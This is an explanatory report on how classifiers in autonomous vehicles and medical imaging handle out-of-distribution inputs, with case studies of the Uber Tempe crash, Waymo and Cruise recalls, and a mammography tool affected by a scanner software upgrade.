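# How classifiers in self-driving cars and medical imaging behave on inputs outside their training distribution

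## What it means for an input to fall outside the training distribution

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. Self-driving cars use classifiers to tell a pedestrian from a cyclist or a stop sign from a speed limit sign, and medical-imaging software uses them to separate scans that show signs of a disease from scans that do not. Developers train a classifier on a finite set of labelled examples, but in use it also receives inputs from kinds of roads and patients that the set did not contain. Engineers call these inputs out-of-distribution (OOD). The classifier still assigns an OOD input to one of its classes, often with about as much confidence as it would a familiar input, so carmakers and hospitals cannot rely on the classifier alone to show that an input is OOD.

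### From an image to a class

Take a picture from a car's front camera that contains one road user, and a classifier with three classes: pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle. The picture reaches the network as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel and colour. The network multiplies and adds these numbers in layer after layer and ends with one number per class, the score. In training, developers feed in labelled pictures and adjust the network's internal weights until the correct class usually gets the highest score. A last step, the softmax function, turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into positive numbers that add up to one:

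$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Developers read $p_k$ as the probability of class $k$. Scores of 4 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for vehicle become $e^4 = 54.6$, $e^1 = 2.7$ and $e^0 = 1$, which sum to 58.3. So $p_k$ for pedestrian is 54.6/58.3, or about 0.94.

A chest X-ray classifier with the two classes "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" works in the same way. If it gives "pneumonia" a score of 1 and "no pneumonia" a score of 0, the probability of pneumonia is 0.73. The software then compares this probability with a threshold, so a hospital that sets the threshold at 0.5 would have the scan flagged, while one that sets it at 0.8 would not, even if both use the same classifier. Systems often also use the largest probability as a confidence score, which is meant to express how far to trust the answer.

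In a self-driving car, later components use the class that the classifier assigns to an object. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the work of an autonomous system into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Classification is part of understanding, which driving engineers call perception and which turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and classes. A prediction component then forecasts how each object will move, a planning component chooses a path, and controllers steer and brake. A classification error can therefore affect every later step. For example, if perception labels a pedestrian as a signpost, the prediction component will not forecast that the pedestrian may step into the road.

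A perception system also has to find an object before it can classify it. An object detector gives each candidate a box, a class and a confidence score, and discards those that score below a threshold. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a detector that finds runways for landing aircraft and set its threshold at 0.695. Low confidence is therefore no protection in itself, because the detector may discard an unfamiliar object with a low score, and a car's planner would then treat that part of the road as empty.

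In a clinic, the effect of a wrong answer depends on how the hospital uses the software. As a triage tool, it sorts the queue so that radiologists see suspicious scans earlier, and a wrong answer causes delay. As a second reader, it gives an opinion in addition to a human reader's, and another person can review disagreements. As an autonomous reader, it classifies some scans that no radiologist looks at, so a wrong class goes straight into the patient's record.

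### Unfamiliar inputs and shifted populations

The training distribution is the population of inputs, with their relative frequencies, from which the training data are drawn. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that is absent from this distribution or very improbable under it. Almost any photograph is very improbable if every pixel has to match, so the definition has to refer to kinds of input, and kinds have no sharp boundaries. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave them to a network trained on that collection. The network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, 80.4% at a brightness factor of two, 55.2% at three and 37.9% at four. These figures don't show at which step the images left the training distribution.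 Anyone who assembles a set of OOD test images has to choose a boundary, and detection rates measured on the set depend on that choice.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof of why it is hard to learn about inputs outside the training distribution. Suppose a group of inputs has zero probability in training and a positive probability in use. Take two rules for labelling scans as healthy or diseased that give opposite labels on this group and agree everywhere else. Both rules generate identical training data, so a learning method cannot tell them apart, and whatever classifier it produces mislabels at least half of the group under one of the two rules. Any guarantee about such inputs therefore has to come from an assumption about how they relate to inputs that do occur in training.

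A single input can be OOD, whereas a distribution shift is a lasting difference between the inputs a classifier receives in use and those it was trained on. For a driving system trained in Europe, one escaped kangaroo is an OOD input, while moving the fleet to Australia causes a distribution shift. Either can involve a change in the set of classes, the appearance of the images, the frequency of each class, or the relation between image and label.

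When an input belongs to a class that the classifier was not trained to recognize, none of the labels it can choose from is correct. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a vision system for which "bicycle" is an unknown concept. A similar case in medical imaging is a chest X-ray that shows a disease the developers did not include in the list of labels. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, says that a model should not make a prediction in such a case.

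Images can look different from the training images even when the correct class is one the classifier was trained on. Researchers call this covariate shift: the distribution of images, $P(X)$, changes, while the probability of each label given the image, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. The usual example is a driving system trained on daytime pictures and used at night. Hodge and colleagues add blurred cameras, worn mountings that vibrate, more fog than the designers anticipated, and a car built for American roads but imported to Britain. For medical images, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists changes in view, image quality, scanning protocol and patient group. Several of these can change together. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) describe a model that outlines brain tumours. It was developed on scans of mostly older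 patients from a high-resolution 3-tesla research scanner, but was meant for ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners. The scanner affects image quality, and the patients' ages affect the size and look of the brain.

A change in prevalence is harder to notice because each scan may look familiar. The frequency of the classes, $P(Y)$, changes, while the appearance of each class, $P(X \mid Y)$, stays the same. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases were malignant at Duke University, 27 of 103 at Emory University, and 447 of 449 in a commercial dataset. Performance dropped between institutions, but the patients' ages also differed, so the drop cannot be attributed to prevalence alone.

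A change in prevalence can make a classifier's flags less reliable even when nothing else changes. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) uses the example of a classifier that flags 80% of diseased scans and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. If 500 of 1,000 scans show disease, this classifier flags 400 diseased scans and 50 healthy ones, so 89% of its flags are correct. If only 100 of the 1,000 show disease, it flags 80 diseased scans and 90 healthy ones, so 47% of its flags are correct. In the paper's tests across 30 medical classification tasks, prevalence shifts distorted the probabilities that models reported, made the old threshold a poor choice and left the developer's performance figures out of date.

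The relation between image and label can also change. Castro and colleagues give the example of hospitals that use different grading scales, or that have trainees label the scans instead of senior radiologists, so that the same image gets one label in the training data and another in the clinic. They see no clear remedy for this except recalibrating the labels or relabelling some of the data. A disease can also look different in the anatomy of a new population. In driving, the relation would change if an authority gave an existing lane marking a new meaning. When only the labelling rule has changed, a component that inspects images cannot detect the change, because the images are the same as before.

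These distinctions matter because a correction for one kind of change can do harm under another. If only disease prevalence has changed, a hospital can often correct the model by rescaling its output probabilities. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) warns that the same correction may drastically worsen those probabilities if the images changed instead. The two causes can be hard to distinguish from the outputs alone because a new scanner and a rise in disease may both produce more high scores.

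### Three boundaries that do not coincide

Engineers and regulators write down the conditions and uses a system is meant for, but nobody writes down the training distribution, which follows from whatever data someone managed to collect. The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated driving system (ADS) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its developers designed it to drive. The intended use of a medical device covers the patients, images and purpose for which a regulator has authorised it.

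The runway detector shows that a dataset can differ substantially from a written ODD. Dario and colleagues defined the detector's ODD partly by a cone of positions and angles from which an aircraft may approach. Of the 12,212 synthetic training images in a public dataset, 7,868, or about 64%, fell inside that cone. The remaining third would have been in the training distribution of any network trained on the full set, despite being outside the ODD, so the team removed those images before training. The ODD also required clear daylight and good weather, but nobody could check the images for these conditions because the dataset had no record of either.

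An input can also fall inside the operational design domain (ODD) but be barely covered by the training data. Hodge and colleagues consider a car developed for the European market. A Chinese traffic sign is outside this car's ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the classifier may never learn that sign if only a handful of training images contain it.

Neither kind of boundary determines whether an answer is right. Some of the brightened CIFAR-10 images are clearly unfamiliar, but the network classified more than a third of them correctly at the highest setting. A safeguard that rejected all of these images would discard correct answers, which in a car might mean needless stops.

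Classifiers also make mistakes on familiar inputs. The network that Guérin and colleagues tested misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. They also evaluated an ideal OOD detector, one that flags every unfamiliar input and passes every familiar one. Even in tests where all the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, it typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors occurred on familiar images. Hodge and colleagues describe a similar failure on the road, in which the model fails to learn a sign that is present in the data, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a related failure, in which an image looks entirely valid and the output looks confident, but the internal features that normally support the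 output are missing.

An input can be within a classifier's authorised use and still be OOD. Castro and colleagues note that patients usually have a biopsy only after a skin examination raises suspicion. A classifier trained on biopsy-confirmed images has therefore been trained on few moles that looked harmless to doctors. If a regulator authorised it for pigmented skin lesions in general, a harmless-looking mole would be within the authorised use but far from most of the training data. Changes in equipment can also make inputs OOD within an authorised use, and the imaging cases later in this report include a software upgrade on mammography machines.

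*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a milder case, in which a classifier ran live at two screening services with starting thresholds set from historical data. The classifier flagged 11.3% of screened people at one service and 12.3% at the other, both above target, while the human first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team reset the thresholds, and the classifier's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. It ranked cancers above healthy breasts as well in live use as in the earlier retrospective study, with an area under the curve (a measure of ranking on which 1 is perfect) of 0.98 in both. Even if few of those mammograms were OOD individually, the population had shifted enough to make the old thresholds wrong, although the classifier was being used as planned.

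### Why the classifier answers anyway

A classifier that has only the classes "cat" and "dog" will label a picture of a frog as one of the two. Softmax gives the classes scores that sum to one whatever the picture contains, so with two classes the higher score is always at least 0.5. Developers can add an "other" class, but they can collect only a finite number of examples for it.

The formula also discards information that might have helped, because it uses only the differences between scores. Subtracting 10 from each of the scores 4, 1 and 0 gives −6, −9 and −10, and the top class still gets a probability of 0.94, although every class now scores far lower. Zhao notes more generally that softmax probabilities are relative scores among known classes and need not measure whether the input belongs to any of them. Doubling the original scores to 8, 2 and 0 also doubles the differences, which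 raises the top class's probability from 0.94 to 0.997.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that stretching an input can push a classifier's confidence arbitrarily close to one. The theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within region $l$ its scores follow a linear formula, $f(x) = V^l x + a^l$, where the matrix $V^l$ has one row per class. The theorem assumes that no region's matrix contains two identical rows, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Then, for almost every input $x$, if we scale it to $\alpha x$ and let $\alpha$ grow without bound, the probability the network gives some class tends to one.

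The proof works by multiplying the input $x$ by an ever larger factor $\alpha$, which moves it along a straight line away from the origin. Since there are only finitely many regions and each is convex, the line eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From there on a single linear formula applies, and the gap between the top score and every other score grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The softmax probability of the top class therefore approaches 1, just as it rose when the scores 4, 1 and 0 were doubled. Rescaling all the scores by a constant, a common way of tempering overconfident networks, only means that $\alpha$ must be larger to produce the same confidence.

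The theorem "does not directly apply" to images from cameras and scanners, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because pixel values lie between a minimum and a maximum, so an image cannot be scaled without bound. The proof also covers only networks that compute a linear function within each region of their input space, which excludes vision transformers because their attention layers do not. The same work proves that radial basis function networks, an older design whose scores fade with distance from the training examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data, so high confidence there is not common to all classifiers.

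Networks can still be highly confident on noise images whose pixel values stay within the permitted range. Hein and colleagues took random noise images, scaled each until the network reached 99.9% confidence, and then forced the pixel values back into that range. Across four datasets, normally trained networks still gave more than 95% confidence on between 98.7% and 99.9% of these images.

Tests with real photographs are less extreme than tests with noise of that sort, but they matter more in practice because cameras do not produce such noise. A network trained on CIFAR-10 gave its own test images an average top probability of 0.95. On photographs of house numbers, none of which belonged to any of its classes, the average fell only to 0.80, and a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted 78% of the house numbers. Hein and colleagues then trained a network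 to give low confidence on noise, which reduced the average for house numbers to 0.26. The average for photographs from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes of object, stayed at 0.76. The method lowered confidence on images unlike the training photographs but not on new objects in a familiar kind of photograph, which is closer to what a car or a hospital encounters. A wrong answer that neither the classifier nor its confidence score flags is a silent failure.

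### Four questions

A wrong class does not have to end in a collision or a missed cancer, because other parts of the system, and people, may still step in. Four questions follow the course of events:

1. Did the system recognise the input as unfamiliar? This is the task of an OOD detector, a component that scores how unfamiliar an input is and raises a flag above a threshold.
2. Did the system withhold its answer? A warning light that leaves the wrong class in place, for the planner or the radiologist to use, has changed little.
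3. Was the resulting state safe? For a car this means a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. For a scan it means a place in a queue that somebody will read in time.
4. Did a person decide well, with the information and the time available?

Handling an unfamiliar input takes four steps: the system must detect that the input is unfamiliar, treat its classification as unreliable and respond safely, and anyone overseeing it must act correctly on its warnings. A car that detects an unfamiliar obstacle and treats its classification as unreliable, but then stops across a railway crossing, has failed at the third step. A radiologist who overrules a correct warning has failed at the fourth. If the software never issued a warning, the failure began at the first step, even if a radiologist signed the report.

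## What driving systems did with unexpected objects and road layouts

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system (ADS) struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the data the car had recorded, including the labels the ADS gave the woman as it approached. Few later cases have such detailed records. For most, the main public source is a safety recall filing, in which a company describes the defect in its own product to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

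### The Tempe crash

The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), eight radars and ten cameras. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber limited its tests in Tempe to mapped routes and speeds of up to 45 mph, but allowed them at night. The crash happened within the car's operational design domain (the conditions it was meant to drive in), at about 45 mph on a mapped route, on a dry road with street lighting.

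The ADS labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. The label determined what goal, if any, the ADS assigned to the object. For example, if the ADS labelled an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle, it usually assigned it the goal of driving along that lane. The ADS predicted the object's path from its goal and earlier positions, and changed its own planned path if the two crossed.

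Radar first picked up the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was roughly 110 metres away. She was in the left-turn lanes and walking towards the right-hand lane, where the SUV was. The ADS then recorded these labels and predictions:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
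| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Stationary, or along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane and fully in its path |

The predictions kept returning to "stationary" because Uber's software stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. A tracker needs positions from at least two different times to estimate velocity. After each change the ADS had one position and no velocity, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. The sensors had been following the woman across the road for several seconds, and the ADS reported no sensor faults, but the path prediction did not use the earlier measurements.

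A steady label alone would not have fixed this. When the ADS kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a few tenths of a second, it regained a track history, but it combined that history with the label's goal and predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. Under a steady "other" label, it would have treated her as stationary, because the software gave unknown objects no goal. Only a steady "pedestrian" label could have led to a path based on her observed velocity, and even then she would have had no goal, because the software gave goals only to pedestrians near a crosswalk. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

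The ADS labeled the woman "other" several times. Uber's software treated any object with that label as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the SUV's path. A cautious design would slow down for an unknown object, since nobody can be sure how it will move.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the automated driving system planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later that plan no longer worked. The SUV was then travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from her. Uber had capped the system's braking at 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could build up at 5 m/s³, so the system needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. The SUV could not have stopped in time within those limits.

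Under the same limits, a stop from 45 mph takes about 42 metres. When the ADS first labelled the woman a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the SUV was still about 50 metres away, judging by its recorded speeds. A correct prediction at that moment would have left the SUV enough room to stop, with about 0.4 seconds to spare.

The ADS did not brake 1.2 seconds before impact either. When avoiding a collision required more than the permitted braking, the software held back its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms could otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. If the permitted braking could not prevent the collision after that second, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, but would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. In Tempe the alert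 came 0.2 seconds before the SUV hit the woman.

Volvo's own emergency braking might have acted as a backup, but it switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between the systems' commands.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the operator looking down towards her phone for an extended period as the SUV approached the pedestrian. She looked up about a second before impact, began to steer 0.02 seconds before it and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's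 weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It also faulted Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works.

In the Tempe crash, the classifier never gave the right label, the system did not become more cautious when it assigned the label "other", the software withheld hard braking, and the operator was not watching the road. The official probable cause is the operator's inattention, although people sometimes cite the crash as a classification failure.

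Uber later changed the software so that an object kept its track history when its label changed. It also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software and reported that the ADS labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. Uber's engineers had already studied this crash, so the result is weak evidence of how the new software would handle a different unexpected situation. It also doesn't show how much each change contributed, because Uber made several at once.

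### Errors in prediction and in hazard values

In Tempe the ADS predicted the wrong path because it had mislabeled the object, but an ADS can also label an object correctly and still predict its movement badly. In March 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph. The bus was articulated, with front and rear sections connected by a joint. Cruise recalled the software on 300 vehicles and said that the car had recognized the bus and at first detected both sections, but that the rear section then blocked its view of the front one. According to Cruise, the car kept predicting the bus's movement from the front section, which it could no longer see, and braked too late to avoid hitting the rear section.

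Prediction also failed in Phoenix in December 2023, when a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out across two lanes. A car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. In its recall of 444 vehicles, Waymo attributed the collisions to the mismatch between the direction the pickup faced and the direction it was moving, which led the automated driving system to predict the wrong path. As the second collision illustrates, cars with the same software are likely to repeat each other's mistakes in the same situation, which human drivers usually don't.

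In May 2024 an empty Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley drove into a wooden utility pole, an ordinary stationary object, at 8 mph. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles and explained that the software had given the pole too low a damage score, a number for how much harm a collision with an object would do. The map also lacked a hard edge between the alley and the pole. The planner needs damage scores so that the car can drive over a plastic bag but not into a wall. If a pole's score is too low, the automated driving system can detect the pole, locate it correctly and still drive into it.

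Waymo's recall of 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 is harder to classify. It followed a series of low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, none of which caused injuries. Waymo described the defect as a raised risk of hitting such barriers, which fits equally well with a perception system that misses a thin chain or a planner that treats a detected chain as harmless. A driving system can also detect a hazard and respond too weakly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how Waymo's cars might slow but not stop for flooded lanes.

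### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and the following spring some of its cars entered stretches of freeway that were closed for construction. The company described the events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the filing for a recall of 3,871 vehicles. One car entered a construction zone in Phoenix on April 11, and five more such events followed on April 19. In each case the car "did not recognize" the signs closing the ramp and drove past them. The closures were planned in advance, so Waymo could in principle have known about them without relying on the cars' cameras. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes that improved the cars' awareness of closures.

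On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off an adjacent lane and entered lanes under construction. Waymo's safety committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again. SFist (2026) reported that the pause covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. At least one car had passengers. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a couple whose car sped through a construction zone in May with police in pursuit.

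In the filing, Waymo says the cause was that the ADS failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second explanation resembles the pole case. As a simplified example, suppose a planner adds up penalties for each possible path and chooses the path with the lowest total. If it assigns 5 points to crossing a line of cones and 8 to passing close to a truck, it will cross the cones to get away from the truck, even if it has recognised every cone. Raising the penalty for crossing cones would correct that choice, but training on more images of cones would not.

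Because of the "and/or" in the filing, it is unclear which cause applied to each of the seven cars. Waymo attributed the Phoenix events to recognition failures. The Bay Area events were failures of recognition, hazard ranking, or both.

Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on June 8, and the company reported it on June 12, according to an acknowledgement letter from NHTSA (2026). The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority relative to other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles in these zones. Waymo separately changed its operations to identify planned closures and give its remote assistance staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

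By June 29 every Waymo vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that the company began to resume freeway driving on June 25 and reopened freeway rides to the public on July 29, starting in Phoenix.

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites Waymo's next recall filing for eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Wilkins quotes from the same filing that Waymo updated its software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". The November 9 incidents, in which three cars entered lanes closed off with cones, happened after that update.

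On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways under both its deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) describes the two recent incidents that the DMV cited. In one, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Rivers adds that this car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. These accounts do not establish whether the ADS failed to recognise the police manoeuvre or recognised it but gave it too little priority.

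The California DMV found an "imminent hazard" because Waymo's cars repeatedly entered construction zones despite the company's corrective actions (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then stopped all freeway driving, which affected the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second such halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

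On November 19 Waymo filed a second recall over closed lanes. It covered 4,488 vehicles with the fifth- or sixth-generation ADS, and Rivers takes this to be the whole driverless fleet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). In the meantime the company kept the cars off freeways, which narrows the operational design domain and works whether or not the ADS can recognise a closure.

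The cause is also unclear in the second recall. Wilkins quotes a description of the cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes it to the DMV, but his link leads to Waymo's filing. The wording could describe a failure to detect the closure, a failure to act on it, or both.

Waymo filed a separate recall on the same day over how its cars responded to police officers directing traffic by hand. The recall came after a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions and then briefly had its view of the officer blocked. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. If the car moved because it lost sight of the officer, the error resembled those in Tempe and in the Cruise crash, where the ADS also mishandled information it had gathered moments before. Waymo finished updating the software for this defect on November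 6, before it filed the recall.

The June remedy did not end the closed-lane entries, but it may have made them rarer. The first filing describes 13 events in April and May, and the second 11 in October and November. Comparing the two periods would require the number of freeway miles the cars drove and closures they passed in each, which neither filing's reported figures include. Waymo's software fix for passing stopped school buses, the subject of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), also did not end the violations, most of which Claims Journal dates to after the update.

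### Setting the cases against the miles driven

A list of failures cannot show how often an ADS fails, because it leaves out the times a car handled a situation correctly. In a company analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which Fortune reported in November 2026, Waymo found that its fleet as a whole was involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Rivers cites another company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

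Waymo produced the analysis and chose what counted as "comparable". That choice affects the result because crash rates vary by city and road type, and because people don't report every minor crash to the police. Correcting the benchmark for unreported crashes raises the human crash rate. Still, a modest error in the benchmark would not remove an 82% difference. If the figure is about right, the fleet caused or suffered far less injury than human drivers would have over the same miles, even with all the failures described here up to June.

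The closed-lane events hardly affect such a figure, however, because none of the 24 events in the two filings led to a reported injury, and so none counts as an injury crash. A car that drives at speed past road workers without hitting them adds miles to the total but no crashes. The analysis also ended in June, before the autumn events.

Most of the miles were probably driven on city streets, since Waymo offered freeway rides to the public for only about six months of the period. An average over all miles can hide a poor record on a small share of them. Suppose the ADS had twice as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers on 2% of the miles, and about 14% as many on the other 98%. Its overall rate would be 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 0.14, or about 0.18 times the human rate, which is the same 82% reduction.

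Deaths are too rare for 270 million miles to show much about how a fleet's death rate compares with that of human drivers. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million vehicle miles, so human drivers would be expected to have about three over that distance. A fleet with the same death rate would still have no deaths about one time in twenty. The most severe crashes can therefore show that a kind of failure is possible long before anyone can measure its rate. In Cruise's October 2023 crash, for example, the car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

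Crashes caused by shared software also tend to come in groups. Seven cars entered the Bay Area construction lanes on one day, and five of the six Phoenix events happened on another. Statistical methods that treat each event as independent would overstate the evidence, because seven cars making the same error in similar conditions are closer to one failure than to seven. Shared software also makes a good record less reassuring, since a new road layout can expose a flaw in every car at once.

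Uber's record shows that a crash count can reveal little about how a system will handle an untested situation. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. In two, the Uber car struck something. One of these happened after the operator took over and steered into a parked car to avoid an oncoming vehicle. In the other, the car hit a bent bollard that stuck out into its lane. The records contained mostly other drivers' mistakes, and no sign that the software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

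A fairer test of the freeway cases would divide the number of closed lanes the cars entered by the number they passed, and compare the result with the same figure for human drivers, who also drive into work zones. The crash-rate comparison does not measure how often either group enters closed lanes.

### Whether these inputs were out of distribution

Outsiders cannot confirm that a scene was OOD, because companies do not publish their training data. People still often cite such cases as examples of OOD failure. They usually infer that a scene was rare in training because it is rare on the road, or because the ADS failed on it. The second inference is circular, and classifiers also make mistakes on familiar inputs.

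The towed pickup is the best candidate for an input outside the training distribution. Pickups rarely travel backwards and at an angle across two lanes, so a training set is unlikely to contain many examples. The component that failed was the one that predicts motion. The ADS may have recognised the pickup but been trained on too few examples of pickups moving that way. An OOD detector that checked only single camera images might not have flagged it, because the unusual feature was the relation between the pickup's orientation and its movement.

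The evidence that the Tempe crash was an OOD failure is weaker than the crash's reputation suggests. The NTSB traced the failure to design decisions in Uber's software, which assigned no goals to pedestrians away from crosswalks and did not use an object's track history after its label changed. Those rules would also have caused trouble with a familiar object if its label had changed for another reason, such as a partly blocked view. A person pushing a bicycle across a dark road may well have been rare in Uber's data, and the alternating labels are what one would expect from a classifier when an object falls between its classes, but the NTSB's account of the software gives no count of such scenes.

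Articulated buses are common in San Francisco, and utility poles are common almost everywhere. Cruise blamed a prediction that relied on a hidden part of the bus, and Waymo blamed a low damage score and a gap in its map. Neither explanation requires an unfamiliar input. These are the only explanations on record, but they may be incomplete because both companies had an interest in describing a narrow defect that they had already fixed.

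Construction zones are a familiar category, and Waymo had good reason to collect examples of them after April. But the spacing of cones, signs, lighting and machinery differs from one zone to the next, so a system trained on many closures can still meet an arrangement unlike any of them. This would explain why the problem came back after the June update. A planner that still ranked cones too low would explain it equally well.

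Companies could use data they already hold to settle whether a lack of training examples caused a failure. They could count the training scenes that resemble the one in which the car failed, and check whether any OOD detector on board gave that scene a high score. They could also retrain the system with more scenes of that kind and change nothing else. If the failure then disappeared on new scenes of the same kind, a lack of training examples would be the likely cause. The published remedies do not allow this test, because the June update, like Uber's, changed several parts of the system at once.

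## What imaging classifiers did with unfamiliar patients, scanners and findings

Most of the published evidence on unfamiliar scans comes from studies in which researchers run thousands of old hospital scans through a commercial tool and compare its answers with what doctors found. Outsiders can't rerun a robotaxi's mistake this way without recordings and software that the companies hold. The imaging studies produce error rates, which the driving cases mostly lack. The errors harmed nobody, because the tools played no part in those patients' care.

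### New software on the mammography machines

Researchers in Scotland tested Mia, a breast-screening tool from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 screening examinations from the Grampian region from April 2016 to March 2019. Mia gives each examination a score between 0 and 1, and Kheiron had set the threshold for calling a woman back at 0.1117. All five machines in Grampian were Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Kheiron had trained Mia on images from machines made by Hologic and three other manufacturers, but nobody had evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions.

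At Kheiron's threshold, Mia flagged 47.7% of women to be called back, while the screening service had called back 5.0%. Mia flagged 438 of the 450 cancers that screening had found, but also nearly half of the healthy examinations. It still ranked the examinations well, with an area under the curve of 0.95.

Kheiron then used part of the Grampian data to choose a higher threshold for the site. At that threshold, Mia's monthly screening recall rate jumped suddenly on four of the five machines. Information stored with the images linked the jumps to an upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The monthly rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% with the old version and between 23.8% and 38.6% with the new one, although Mia itself had not changed. A change in the women attending is unlikely to explain the jumps, since the machines were upgraded at different times. The first human readers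 did about as well as before, flagging 85.4% of cancers before the upgrade and 87.9% after it.

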